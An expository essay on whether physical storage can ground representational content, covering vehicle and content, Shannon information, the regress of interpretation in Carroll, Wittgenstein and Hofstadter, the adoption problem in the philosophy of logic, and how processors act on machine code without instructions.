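# Storage and Meaning: Whether Physical Organisation Can Ground What a Representation Means

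## Storage, vehicle and content

A representation is a physical item that stands for something else. A map stands for a territory and a thermometer reading for a temperature, and many cognitive scientists hold that some patterns of brain activity stand for places, faces or predators. As Martínez (2025) notes in *Mental Representation*, the modern debate about how one physical thing can be about another usually starts with Franz Brentano, who in 1874 described mental states as directed toward an object. For about the past forty years, philosophers have tried to explain that directedness in terms a natural scientist could accept. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same problem, because they explain a network's behaviour by what its internal states stand for.

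Physical marks, such as a row of magnetised spots on a disk, do not by themselves show what they mean. A second row added to explain the first would need explaining in turn, and so on without end. Can the physical organisation of a system (the arrangement and causal connections of its parts) end this regress? The ordinary phrase "stored information" makes this question hard to ask clearly, because it covers both the marks and what they mean.

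### A groove without a player

A vinyl record has a spiral groove of varying shape. As the record turns on a turntable, the groove makes a stylus vibrate, and the player turns the vibration into sound. If every record player vanished, the grooves would keep their shape. That is enough for storage but not for carrying music. *Storage* means keeping an item in a physical state from which some process could recover it, whatever the item means.

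In 1857 Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville, a Parisian typographer, patented a device that traced sound as a wavy line on soot-blackened paper. First Sounds' *The Phonautograms of Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville* explains that he wanted people to study the lines by eye and never intended anyone to play them back. On 9 April 1860 he recorded "Au clair de la lune", the earliest recognisable recording of a human voice. Nobody heard it until 2008, when First Sounds, a group of audio historians and engineers, released a version made with software that followed the line as if it were a record groove.

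The line alone does not fix a playback speed. Scott had traced a tuning fork alongside the voice, and the fork's trace works as a clock for anyone who knows its frequency, but his notes on the frequency were inconsistent. In a 2008 working paper, First Sounds took his "five hundred [simple] vibrations" to mean 125 Hz, but then found that speed far too slow. The group released the song at a speed that fits a 500 Hz fork, which sounded right and gave the voice of a woman or an adolescent. Early in 2009, according to First Sounds' *Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville's Phonautograms*, the group heard another recording, in which Scott indirectly identifies himself as the speaker, and settled on 250 Hz. At half the earlier speed, the singer sounds very much like Scott. The soot did not change during these revisions, and the fork's trace, which could settle how to read the voice, also had to be interpreted.

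Douglas Hofstadter, in *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?* (1979), calls a record an information-bearer and its player an information-revealer, and contrasts the pair with a jukebox. Pressing two buttons on a jukebox produces a song, but nobody would look for the song in the buttons. He gives four reasons for treating the record differently: the music does not seem to be in the player's mechanism; stretches of groove match stretches of sound at any level of detail; the same player produces other sounds from other records; and the record and player are easy to separate. He treats DNA as a hard case, because an organism develops only through a mass of cellular chemistry that the DNA does not code for.

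Even a perfect record player produces only vibrations in the air. Hofstadter imagines a recording of a Bach sonata that drifts out of the galaxy and reaches an alien civilisation. Its engineers might work out how to turn the groove into sound, but in his view they would still be far from deciphering the recording unless the sounds affected them in a way comparable to the emotional effects on human listeners.

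### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's *vehicle* from its *content*. The vehicle is the physical item that does the representing, such as a groove, a voltage, a codon in DNA or a pattern of activation in a network. The content is what the vehicle represents. According to Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, a state has content if it represents things as being a certain way, and it is accurate when things are that way. In the record case, if the groove is taken as a record of a performance, the groove is the vehicle and the performance is its content, and the groove can be more or less faithful to the performance. An *interpretation* is an assignment of content to a vehicle. If somebody writes the assignment down, as a mapmaker does in the key to a map, the interpretation is also a stored item.

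In Egan's example of an adding machine, one mapping sorts the machine's physical states into numerals, and a second, the interpretation, assigns numbers to the numerals. The states for 2 and 3 cause the machine to go into the state for 5, and this causal process involves only physical states. Numbers enter only with the interpretation, and anyone who says that the machine's states represent numbers has to justify that mapping.

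Confusing vehicle and content leads to mistakes. The crudest is to expect them to share properties, but the groove for a loud passage is silent, and a brain state that represents red need not be red. A less obvious mistake occurs in interpretability research, which tries to explain trained neural networks by their internal workings. Iwan Williams's *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows that researchers use "feature", a central term in the field, for both vehicles and contents. An influential paper on image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) describes features as connected by weights, so they must be parts of the network. The same paper also says that neurons recognise "dog related features" such as heads, which are things shown in the image. Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes apply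 it to neurons, or to directions in activation space, the space whose points are a network's possible patterns of activity.

Williams complains that this usage blurs two research questions. The first is what the network represents, for example dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The second is which part of the network does the representing, whether a single neuron or a direction across many, and in which layer. If a researcher finds a direction along which activity rises whenever the picture contains a dog, they have located a candidate vehicle. Calling it "the dog feature" makes the content look settled as well, though every dog in the test pictures may also have been fluffy. Similarly, counting neurons does not tell us how many contents there are, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

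One reader of Williams's post replied that this double use may be less confusing than the difference between features that researchers find through local statistics and features that they find through their impact on the entire computation. That second dispute is real, but it is largely about vehicles. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the internal objects that "feature" may refer to. Even if researchers agreed on one of these, they would still have to work out what it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe this remaining problem as the search for a theory of content, which would explain what makes a given representation represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things.

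### Why capacity does not measure meaning

Engineers can measure exactly how much a device stores, but this is not a measure of meaning. The standard unit, the bit, comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit. *N* such devices have 2^*N* possible joint states, and so store log₂ 2^*N* = *N* bits. Shannon granted that messages frequently have meaning, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." For the engineer, it matters only that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages.

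Warren Weaver, in his *Introduction* to Shannon's theory, gives an extreme case in which a closed relay stands for the full text of the King James Bible and an open relay stands for the word "Yes". The choice between them is one bit, as it is for any other pair. The relay can stand for the Bible only because the text is already available at the receiving end, so it works much like the jukebox's buttons.

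Recent measurements on language models make the point from the other direction, because the researchers chose meaningless data on purpose. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted to know how much a model can hold about its training data. With ordinary text that is hard to tell, since a model can produce a sentence it has never met by relying on general patterns. They therefore trained models on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random, where no pattern exists to learn. A token drawn from *V* equally likely options carries log₂ *V* bits, so the information in the whole dataset, *H*(*X*), is known exactly. The trained model's probabilities give the shorter description of the same data that becomes possible with the model to hand, *H*(*X* | *θ*). Memorisation is the saving:

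mem = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *θ*)

As the dataset grows, the saving rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. For GPT-family models, this was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so capacity in this sense depends on what training can put into the weights as well as on the hardware.

The number of bits stored per parameter varies with the experimental set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for small transformers trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00, possibly an underestimate, for an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. None of these measurements required the stored data to mean anything.

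The number of bits in a byte does not determine what the byte means. Read as a binary number, for example, 01001011 is 64 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 75. The same byte represents the letter "K" under the format Cerf (1969) proposed in *ASCII format for Network Interchange*, which sends the standard seven-bit character code, 1001011 for "K", in an eight-bit byte with a leading zero. In a greyscale image, the byte sets the brightness of one dot.

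| Convention | What 01001011 stands for |
|---|---|
| Binary number, largest place first | 75 |
| Binary number, smallest place first | 210 |
| ASCII character | K |
| Grey level, 0 black and 255 white | a dark grey, 29% of the way to white |
| Grey level, 0 white and 255 black | a light grey, 29% of the way to black |

Every row uses the same eight bits in the same order on the same chip. Mackenzie's *Coded Character Sets History and Development* defines a character code as "a set of meanings associated with a set of bit patterns", and a bit pattern alone lacks that association. A programmer can add a label that marks the byte as text, but the label is also a bit pattern, so it too needs a meaning associated with it.

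Weaver warned against concluding from Shannon's remark that the engineering side has no bearing on meaning. Capacity, for example, limits how many different contents a set of vehicles can represent, though it does not determine which contents they are. Eight bits have 256 states, so one byte cannot encode 300 distinct shades of grey under any convention.

### Misrepresentation

A stored item can go wrong in two ways. If a fault flips the last bit of 01001011, the byte becomes 01001010 and a text program prints "J" instead of "K". An engineer can detect that fault by comparing the new pattern with the old, without knowing what either means. But a weather station may log 75 degrees on a 60-degree day, and the disk may preserve that entry perfectly. The entry is still false, and to find that out, someone must know what it means and check the actual temperature. Philosophers call this *misrepresentation*.

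A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, and simple theories tend not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the simplest, on which a mental state represents that a cat is present just in case states of that type are always caused by cats. If Joan sees a small fox in poor light and believes that a cat is present, we want to call her belief false. The simple theory doesn't allow this, because a fox has now caused a state of this type, so the type never meant "cat". At best it meant "cat or small fox", which makes her belief true. Any other apparent error would widen the content in the same way and so count as true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the widened content.

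Measures of information have the same limitation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image with a person who sees normally. The person wearing the glasses reaches left for things on the right, and the natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where those things are. Yet both people's visual states carry the same amount of information about the scene, because a consistent flip loses none. Baker and colleagues also find a related problem that arises without any error. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Judged by correlation alone, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

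The two problems are connected, because a state can be in error only if its content is fixed. Egan points out that unless a theory gives a state a determinate condition of accuracy, it cannot support the claim that the state sometimes occurs when that condition fails.

Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation also belongs among the tests for identifying representations. Harding, in a 2023 paper on language models, includes it, arguing that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither explains anything alone, so a list of diagnostic criteria does not need to include misrepresentation. That argument is about how to recognise a representation, so it does not help an account of content on which every representation is true.

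### Two questions

Suppose the byte 01001011 reaches a display, and a dot lights up dark grey. The circuit holds no sentence about what bytes mean, and if it did, something would have to read the sentence. Hence the first question: **how can a system use a stored item without further instructions?**

An answer would explain why the dot is lit without necessarily establishing what the byte means, or that it means anything. A lock responds to the notches of a key, but few people would say that the notches represent the lock. Conversely, a forester can read a tree's age from its rings although, as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads them. Whatever content the rings have comes from the people who use them. Philosophers call such content derived, and they call content that a system has in its own right original.

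The display raises a further problem of its own. The byte might represent a shade of grey, the voltage that produces the shade, or the brightness of a wall that a camera photographed last week. All three may fit everything the circuit does today. If the wall was really white, the byte is wrong on the last reading and may be perfectly correct on the other two. The second question is therefore: **what makes the content of a stored item determinate, so that it means one thing and not a rival that fits the same evidence?**

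## The regress of interpretation

Set out in steps, the regress of labels that need further labels becomes an argument that nothing means anything:

1. A stored item means something only under an interpretation.
2. Every interpretation is itself a stored item that means something.
3. An endless series of interpretations never gets completed.

Therefore, no stored item means anything.

A byte needs an interpretation (premise 1). That interpretation is another stored item (premise 2), so it needs an interpretation too, and the series has no last member. If each member gets its meaning only from the next, none of them has any meaning (premise 3). Making the series circular would not help. A dictionary defines words using other words and eventually returns to the ones it started with, so a reader who knows none of the words learns nothing from it.

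The conclusion is hard to believe, since anyone who understands the three premises has found meaning in some marks, so at least one premise is presumably false. Premise 2 is an obvious candidate, because it treats every interpretation as explicit, like the written key to a map. An assignment of content might instead be built into whatever uses the item. Premise 1 can also be doubted, because perhaps an item can have content through its relation to the world, without anyone or anything interpreting it. The main answers to the regress differ over which of these two premises they reject.

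| Answer | Premise it rejects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery that acts on stored items | 2 | A mechanism can respond to a mark without storing a statement of what the mark means |
| Tacit content | 2 | A system's organisation can carry an interpretation that nothing in the system states |
| Interpreters | 2 | People lend content to marks, and their own understanding is not one more mark |
| Dispositions | 1 | What a system would do with an item fixes the item's content |
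| Structural correspondence | 1 | A pattern of relations shared with the world fixes it |
| Causes, functions and history | 1 | The item's causes fix it, or the job that selection or learning gave the item |
| Consciousness | 1 | Conscious states have content of their own |

Premise 3 has had fewer opponents. In the 1860s the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that each thought is a sign that a later thought interprets, in an endless series, and he did not consider this a problem. By 1907 he thought that a habit of action could end the series.

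The argument has three versions, which succeed or fail for different reasons. In the regress of use, a stored rule never gets applied. In the regress of understanding, a message never gets read. In the regress of correctness, people apply the rule and read the message, but nothing makes one way of doing so right and another wrong.

### The regress of use

The classic statement is Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue about an argument from Euclid:

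- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, and challenges Achilles to make it accept Z. Achilles points out that Z follows. The Tortoise treats this as a further claim, (C) "If A and B are true, Z must be true", and agrees to that too, provided Achilles writes it in his notebook, but still does not accept Z. It explains that somebody might grant A, B and C without granting (D) "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true". Achilles writes down D, and then needs (E), which adds D to the conditions. Some months later, the notebook is nearly full. By the Tortoise's count they have reached a thousand and one steps, with "several millions more to come".

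The Tortoise has enough information but does not take the step from accepted premises to a conclusion. If P stands for "A and B", then C is "if P, then Z", and D is "if P, and if P then Z, then Z". D is true whatever P and Z are about, so it gives the Tortoise no information about triangles, and the same is true of E and every later premise. A reasoner who can take the step does not need D, and D does not help one who cannot, because using D requires a step of the same kind.

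A memory chip that held only conditionals would be in the Tortoise's position. Without circuitry that reacts to a stored conditional, adding more conditionals only changes how much the chip holds. Carroll did not diagnose the problem himself. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody replied to the dialogue in his lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published a year earlier drew responses at once. Philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue as a classic.

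Gilbert Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), made a similar argument against the view that all skill is applied theory. On that view, a person acts intelligently by first considering a truth about how to act and then putting it into practice. But a chess player who knows many good maxims still has to pick one that suits the position and apply it, and can do both well or badly. If doing them well required consulting a further maxim, the player would have to pick and apply that one well too, which would require another, and so the player could never make a move.

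The usual reply to Ryle is that people can use what they know without first considering it. In Carl Ginet's 1975 example, a person opens a door by turning the knob without first reciting that turning knobs opens doors. This is a fair objection if Ryle meant to show that skill involves no knowledge of facts. But it doesn't defend the theory he attacked, because it allows knowledge to lead to action without being consulted first.

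### The regress of understanding

Suppose someone finds a sealed bottle on a beach with a note inside. Hofstadter, in *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?*, separates three layers. The *frame message* is that this is a message at all, which the finder gathers from the dry paper in the sealed bottle. The *outer message* is how to decode the note, which here means recognising that it is in Japanese. The *inner message* is what the sender wanted to convey, such as a call for help.

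The sender cannot usefully write "This message is in Japanese" in Japanese in the note, because only someone who reads Japanese could read the sentence. Adding translations into twenty languages would help in practice, but an English speaker would still have to recognise the English one as English. A voice on a shortwave radio that announces "These sounds are a message and not static" informs only listeners who already recognise the sounds as speech. Hofstadter concludes that an outer message is never explicit. It consists of triggers, which are features that set off the right response in a finder equipped to respond.

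This seems to lead to what he calls the "jukebox" theory of meaning. On this theory, a message can be understood only after some "jukebox" adds information to it, so no message has meaning in itself. He notes that this resembles Carroll's trap, with messages about how to read messages in place of rules about how to use rules. He does not accept the theory, and answers that brains are physical things that run without needing instructions on how to run.

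Theories of the mind can fall into the same regress. Suppose that seeing a cat consists in having a picture of it in one's head. A picture is useful only to someone who can look at it, so the theory needs an inner viewer, a *homunculus* or "little man". If the homunculus sees by having a picture in its own head, it needs a viewer too. Descartes warned against this in 1637, when he wrote that images in the brain do not cause sensation by our looking at them with a second pair of eyes. The regress is serious only if the inner viewer needs the ability that the theory is meant to explain. An inner part that does something much simpler, such as comparing the brightness of two points, does not start a regress.

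Not every reader needs instructions. Hofstadter imagines a metal plaque drifting in space, engraved with rows of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots. From the third row on, each number is the sum of the two before it, and an intelligent finder could work this out from the plaque alone. A plaque with only the first two rows would give the finder far too little evidence. In Hofstadter's terms, the longer plaque carries an outer message as well as an inner one, because it can prompt a reader to work out how to read it.

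### The regress of correctness

The nine rows also fit a different rule. Let row *k* have e^((*k*−2)/2) dots, rounded up to a whole number, where e is about 2.718. This also gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34, and both rules put 55 dots in the tenth row. In the eleventh, the addition rule gives 89 and the other gives 91. A finder who engraves 91 dots there has read the plaque and acted on it, using a rule that fits everything on the plaque. Was 91 a mistake? An eleventh row of 89 dots on the plaque would rule out this second rule, but other rules would fit the longer series too.

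Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises this problem for explicitly stated rules. In one example, a pupil who has learned to "add 2" reaches 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil believes this continues the series in the same way, and it would if the order meant "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that". The teacher can offer a formula instead. Cheng observes in *Explaining the Seemingly Self-Interpreting Character of a Formula* that f(*x*) = 2*x* + 2 seems to interpret itself, since putting in 0, 1 and 2 gives 2, 4 and 6. But a pupil could also take the plus sign in an unintended way. Explaining addition as counting two groups of things together leaves the same problem, because the pupil could misinterpret "count".

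Wittgenstein draws the general moral in sections 198 to 201 of the *Investigations*. He begins in section 198 with the worry that whatever a person does will accord with the rule on some interpretation. He answers that an interpretation hangs in the air along with the thing it interprets and cannot support it. Section 201 states the paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because every course of action can be brought into accord with the rule. If so, every course of action can also be brought into conflict with it, and there is no point in speaking of accord or conflict.

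Wittgenstein takes the paradox to rest on a misunderstanding, not to show that rules are empty. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that this grasp shows in what people call following the rule or going against it from case to case. He suggests using the word "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. The word then covers only explicit interpretations, and Wittgenstein rejects premise 1 of the general argument. He appeals instead to practice, saying that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. He adds in section 199 that there could not have been just one occasion in history on which one person followed a rule. Philosophers disagree about how much an appeal to custom explains, and the dispute sharpened in 1982, when Saul Kripke presented the paradox as a sceptical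 challenge, using a rival to addition called "quus".

This regress needs a different kind of answer from the other two. Carroll's Tortoise never draws the conclusion, so a machine that acts without consulting a rule fully answers that problem. Wittgenstein's pupil already acts with confidence, and the question is whether he is continuing the series correctly. Similarly, a device that engraved the eleventh row of Hofstadter's plaque would act without further instructions, but that would not tell us whether the 91 dots it engraved were an error.

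### The adoption problem

The Tortoise refuses a step that it could presumably take. Kripke and Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, ask whether a person who has never taken the step could learn to take it by accepting a statement.

The background is a dispute over the status of logic. According to conventionalism, logical truths are true because people have decided to hold on to them whatever they observe. W. V. O. Quine objected in 1936 that there are infinitely many logical truths, so the conventions have to be general, and deriving any particular truth from them takes an inference. As he put it, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions" (quoted in Cohnitz and Nicolai 2021, *How to Adopt a Logic*). Quine came to treat the laws of logic as very general hypotheses, which scientists could in principle revise in the light of experience. Hilary Putnam then proposed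 dropping one of the classical laws to remove puzzles in quantum mechanics. In *The Question of Logic*, the text of a 1974 lecture, Kripke (2024) argues that logical principles cannot be mere hypotheses, because people need them to formulate and assess any system of hypotheses. He thought that Quine's objection to conventionalism counted just as strongly against Quine's own view.

In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, Birman (2023) develops the point through a character called Harry. Harry does not reason by *universal instantiation*, the step from a statement about all things of some kind to a statement about one of them. He believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a closed box, but he has no view about the raven's colour. A friend tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and Harry accepts this on trust. Can he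 now work out that the raven in the box is black?

Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, spells out what success would require. Harry must not have inferred in accordance with the principle before. He must accept it, he must then begin to infer in accordance with it, and he must do so in virtue of having accepted it. Fiore takes this last condition to mean that Harry uses the principle as a premise, so he would have to reason roughly as follows:

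1. Whoever accepts a universal statement should accept its instances. (The principle)
2. So if I accept "All ravens are black", I should accept its instances. (From 1, by universal instantiation)
3. I do accept "All ravens are black".
4. So I should accept its instances. (From 2 and 3)
5. So if "This raven is black" is one of them, I should accept it. (From 4, by universal instantiation)
6. It is one of them.
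7. So I should accept "This raven is black". (From 5 and 6)

Fiore grants that Harry can recognise universal statements and their instances, and that he can use *modus ponens*, the step from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q", which yields lines 4 and 7. But lines 2 and 5 need universal instantiation, so Harry never gets beyond line 1. A person who lacks modus ponens would have the same trouble with a statement of modus ponens, since it is a conditional about what to accept given certain premises, and applying a conditional takes modus ponens. Padró named the resulting dilemma the *adoption problem*. If Harry already uses universal instantiation, he has nothing to adopt, and if he does not, accepting the principle does not enable him to use it.

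Might the new belief simply cause Harry to see the connection? Perhaps, but then, as Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, explain, defenders of the problem will ask how his case differs from that of a man who starts to instantiate after taking a pill or a blow to the head. Fairbank and Hlobil trace the problem to four claims that cannot all be true:

- People can rationally come to infer in a new way because they have accepted a principle.
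- To do so, they must first make an inference from the principle.
- For some fundamental principles, that inference is an instance of the principle itself.
- People can rationally adopt any logical principle, including the fundamental ones.

### Replies to the adoption problem

Cohnitz and Nicolai think Harry can start with modus ponens and *schematic substitution*, the ability to put particular expressions into a general pattern. He doesn't need anything as strong as universal instantiation. Anyone who speaks a language has this ability to substitute, since a person who understands "Sam kisses Martin" also understands "Martin kisses Sam". A reasoner with both skills can adopt a new rule from a statement of it. In their example, someone has never inferred from a particular case that there is something of that kind. Once told the rule and shown a white piece of paper, this person can conclude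 that something is white.

They concede that a thinker who starts with no logic could not adopt modus ponens. They add that Quine need not worry about this, because he thought people first acquired logic in their behaviour and stated its principles afterwards.

Fiore reaches a similar result about revision. His character Carrie already uses instantiation and modus ponens. When her teachers give her the rule that a statement implies any "or" statement that contains it, she correctly infers "My name is Carrie or 0 = 1". She has adopted a rule in Kripke and Padró's sense. Another character, Barry, instantiates universal statements about sentences but suspends judgement about ravens and everything else. The principle of universal instantiation is a statement about sentences, so Barry can apply it, and it leads him to conclusions about ravens. Fiore calls this *weak adoption* rather than adoption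 in the original sense, because Barry was already making some of the inferences that the principle covers. Fiore corrects Cohnitz and Nicolai on this point. Weak adoption extends a practice to a new subject matter, so it would not help Harry, who has no practice to extend.

Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, compare inference with the Fosbury Flop, the high-jumping technique in which the athlete goes over the bar backwards. Nobody can do the Flop just from knowing a description of it, but the description yields instructions, and training with them yields the skill. Devitt and Roberts first thought that Harry, who does not infer instances from universal statements, could train himself in the same way, by following the instruction "infer an instance from a universal statement you believe". They came to reject this idea because Harry would draw useless conclusions at random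 moments if he followed the instruction as it stands. He needs to know when to follow it, and an instruction of the form "whenever you are in such a situation, do this" is both general and conditional. To follow it, he would need something very like the inferences he lacks.

A coach can get around this problem. When Harry believes that all the animals in the movie talk and that Alex is one of them, and wants to know whether Alex talks, the coach says, "Infer that Alex talks." Harry obeys, and after many such lessons he begins to make the inference unprompted. Devitt and Roberts regard this as rational adoption, since Harry hired the coach because he had accepted the principle. Padró's definition of adoption excludes training, but they reply that excluding it would rule out learning any skill from a description.

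It is a good account of how somebody might acquire the practice, but the principle has only a small role in it. The principle gives Harry a reason to hire the coach, and the same lessons would presumably work on a pupil who had never heard of it. Someone else also has to judge when each inference is appropriate, and Harry must already know what "infer" means.

Boghossian and Wright (2023), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, question two assumptions in the original argument. The first is that Harry must have the practice before he hears the principle, although hearing it might conceivably bring about all the required inferences together. The second is that a rule can guide people only if they draw conclusions from a statement of it. A tennis player may plan to come to the net after a first serve and stay back after a second, and then act on the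 plan throughout a match without deducing anything from it. Boghossian and Wright add that adopting a rule of inference requires some guidance of this kind. If every inference involved following a rule, and following a rule always required another inference, nobody could complete a single inference, as in Carroll's regress.

They then put forward a problem that needs neither assumption, which concerns how Harry understands the word "all". He may be able to use it to report that all the biscuits on a tray are chocolate fingers, but his use of it does not commit him to anything about a particular biscuit. Any statement of universal instantiation contains "all" or an equivalent, and Harry will take the word in his own sense, so the statement cannot convey the new practice to him. If his understanding of "all" did include that practice, the statement would only make him aware of a commitment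 he already had. This version combines the regress of use with the regress of understanding, because Harry cannot use the rule until he understands it, and the understanding he needs includes the ability to use it.

Boghossian and Wright also doubt that anyone could reason their way *out* of these practices. Suppose a scientist decides, "If I give up instantiation and modus ponens, my theory will stop running into trouble." This advice is general and conditional, so applying it to the next case requires both instantiation and modus ponens. The scientist might restrict the two rules, but would need unrestricted rules of the same kind to apply the restrictions.

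None of the replies shows how someone could learn to reason only by accepting statements. Cohnitz and Nicolai begin with modus ponens and the ability to use a language, Carrie and Barry already have habits of inference before their lessons start, and Harry's coach drills him. Fiore says outright that we did not get our everyday logic by accepting principles and drawing their consequences. Some inferential practice has to come from another source, and Devitt and Roberts look to evolution and learning without instruction. They suggest that our ancestors were inferring from general beliefs to particular cases for millions of years before the ancient Greeks began to write down principles of logic.

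## Machinery that acts on a code without reading instructions

People draw conclusions and read messages without getting caught in a regress. Hofstadter argues in *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?* that this is possible because "our brains run without being told how to run". Physical law carries one brain state into the next, so the brain does not need to look up a rule for applying rules. Brains also seem to have inborn hardware for recognising that certain things are messages and for decoding them, and this small ability lets a child start acquiring a language.

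Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, applies the idea to beliefs in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). A mind that believes X and "if X, then Y" will come to believe Y only if it has what he calls a *dynamic*, a process that adds Y when the other two are present. A rock has no such process. Action needs a dynamic too. Suppose a mind concludes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle", a word Yudkowsky made up. The mind will not act on that conclusion unless something in it sends whatever it labels fuzzle to the system that controls its limbs. Giving it the further belief that acting on fuzzle plans is itself fuzzle would not make it act, because that belief is just another labelled item.

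A reader objected that the Tortoise could demand a second dynamic to run the first, then a third to run the second. Yudkowsky replied that "dynamics don't say things; they do things." This seems right, since a process can run without a reader, even though a written description of it needs one. Another reader observed that the line between telling a system something and setting it in motion is blurred, because a faint signal can give a programmable mind a new dynamic. Even a rock could acquire one if somebody first made it into a machine by physical means rather than by argument, roughly as chip makers use furnaces and chemicals to turn silicon into chips.

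In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett argues that an unintelligent machine can take over from an intelligent reader if the work is divided into simple enough jobs. A programmer might start with a component that picks good chess moves, which is as hard to explain as a chess player. The programmer then replaces it with a team: one component lists the legal moves, another scores the resulting positions, and a third compares the scores. Each of these components, or homunculi, needs less intelligence than the team as a whole, and the programmer can split each of them again. Because the jobs keep getting easier, the splitting eventually ends with homunculi that only have to answer yes or no, and a machine can replace them.

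### How a bit pattern causes an addition

The Intel 8080 processor, released in 1974, holds the number it is working on in a small store called the accumulator and keeps other numbers in registers named B, C, D, E, H and L. If the byte 10000001 arrives as an instruction, the processor adds the number in register C to the number in the accumulator. The first five bits select addition and the last three select register C. The byte 10010001, which differs by one bit, makes the processor subtract the number in register C instead.

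The work is done by gates, small circuits whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. In outline, the voltages for the first five bits go to a gate that gives a high output only for the pattern high, low, low, low, low. That output connects the accumulator and the selected register to an adding circuit, and lets the result back into the accumulator. The adding circuit deals with one binary place at a time. It takes a digit from each number, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the place to the right. Its sum output is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and its carry output is 1 if at least two of them are. For 3 + 5, or 011 + 101, it goes like this:

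- Right-hand place: 1 and 1, no carry. Sum 0, carry 1.
- Middle place: 1 and 0, carry 1. Sum 0, carry 1.
- Left-hand place: 0 and 1, carry 1. Sum 0, carry 1.

The last carry becomes a fourth digit, which gives 1000, or 8. The circuit does this without using any statement that 10000 means "add". Intel printed that statement in a manual for programmers, and the chip would work the same without the manual.

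The byte 01001011 can stand for 75, the letter K or a shade of grey. It makes an 8080 processor copy register E into register C, but only if it arrives when the processor is fetching an instruction. When the processor is fetching data, the same byte may be a number to add. The difference depends on the processor's state, not on anything in the byte.

Some processors have another layer of code, called microcode, which breaks each instruction into smaller steps. This makes the chain longer, but it still ends, because the bits of the microcode control gates directly. Programmers also add layers above the processor. The course notes *Languages and language processors* describe a PHP program run by an interpreter written in OCaml, which is run by an interpreter written in x86 code. The chain ends with the microprocessor, which runs the x86 code.

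### Fodor and Searle on where the regress stops

Jerry Fodor used this fact about computers to defend a theory of the mind. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he proposed that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, and understand English by relating its sentences to sentences in Mentalese. Critics asked how people understand Mentalese. If they need a third language for that, they will presumably need a fourth to understand the third, and so on.

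Fodor replied that a computer also has two languages, the one programmers write in and the machine language that a compiler translates it into. The computer needs no further compiler because its engineers built it to use machine language. Formulas in machine language correspond directly to the computer's physical states and operations, and the engineers designed it so that these states follow one another in a way that respects what the formulas mean. Fodor thought that the brain might be built to use Mentalese in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, defenders of the theory usually say that a person thinks in Mentalese but does not interpret it. They can still say that people "understand" Mentalese in a weaker sense, because people's reasoning fits the meanings of its words. For example, a person's inferences fit the truth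 table for "and", though the person need not represent that table.

Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, point out that Fodor's reply invites a further objection. If some language can work without translation, why shouldn't English be that language? Fodor answered that English is learned, whereas Mentalese is innate, but this misses the objection, which was about how people understand a language rather than how they learn it. Laurence and Margolis's better defence is that the language of thought theory does not depend on explaining how people understand English. Its supporters also use it to explain how people reason about situations they have never met and how mental processes can rearrange the parts of a thought, so a critic would have to defeat those arguments too.

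The computer analogy therefore shows that a series of languages can stop, but not where it stops in people. Even in computers, engineers have some choice about where it stops. In the 1970s and 1980s, several companies and laboratories built machines designed to run Lisp, which other computers ran through more layers of software.

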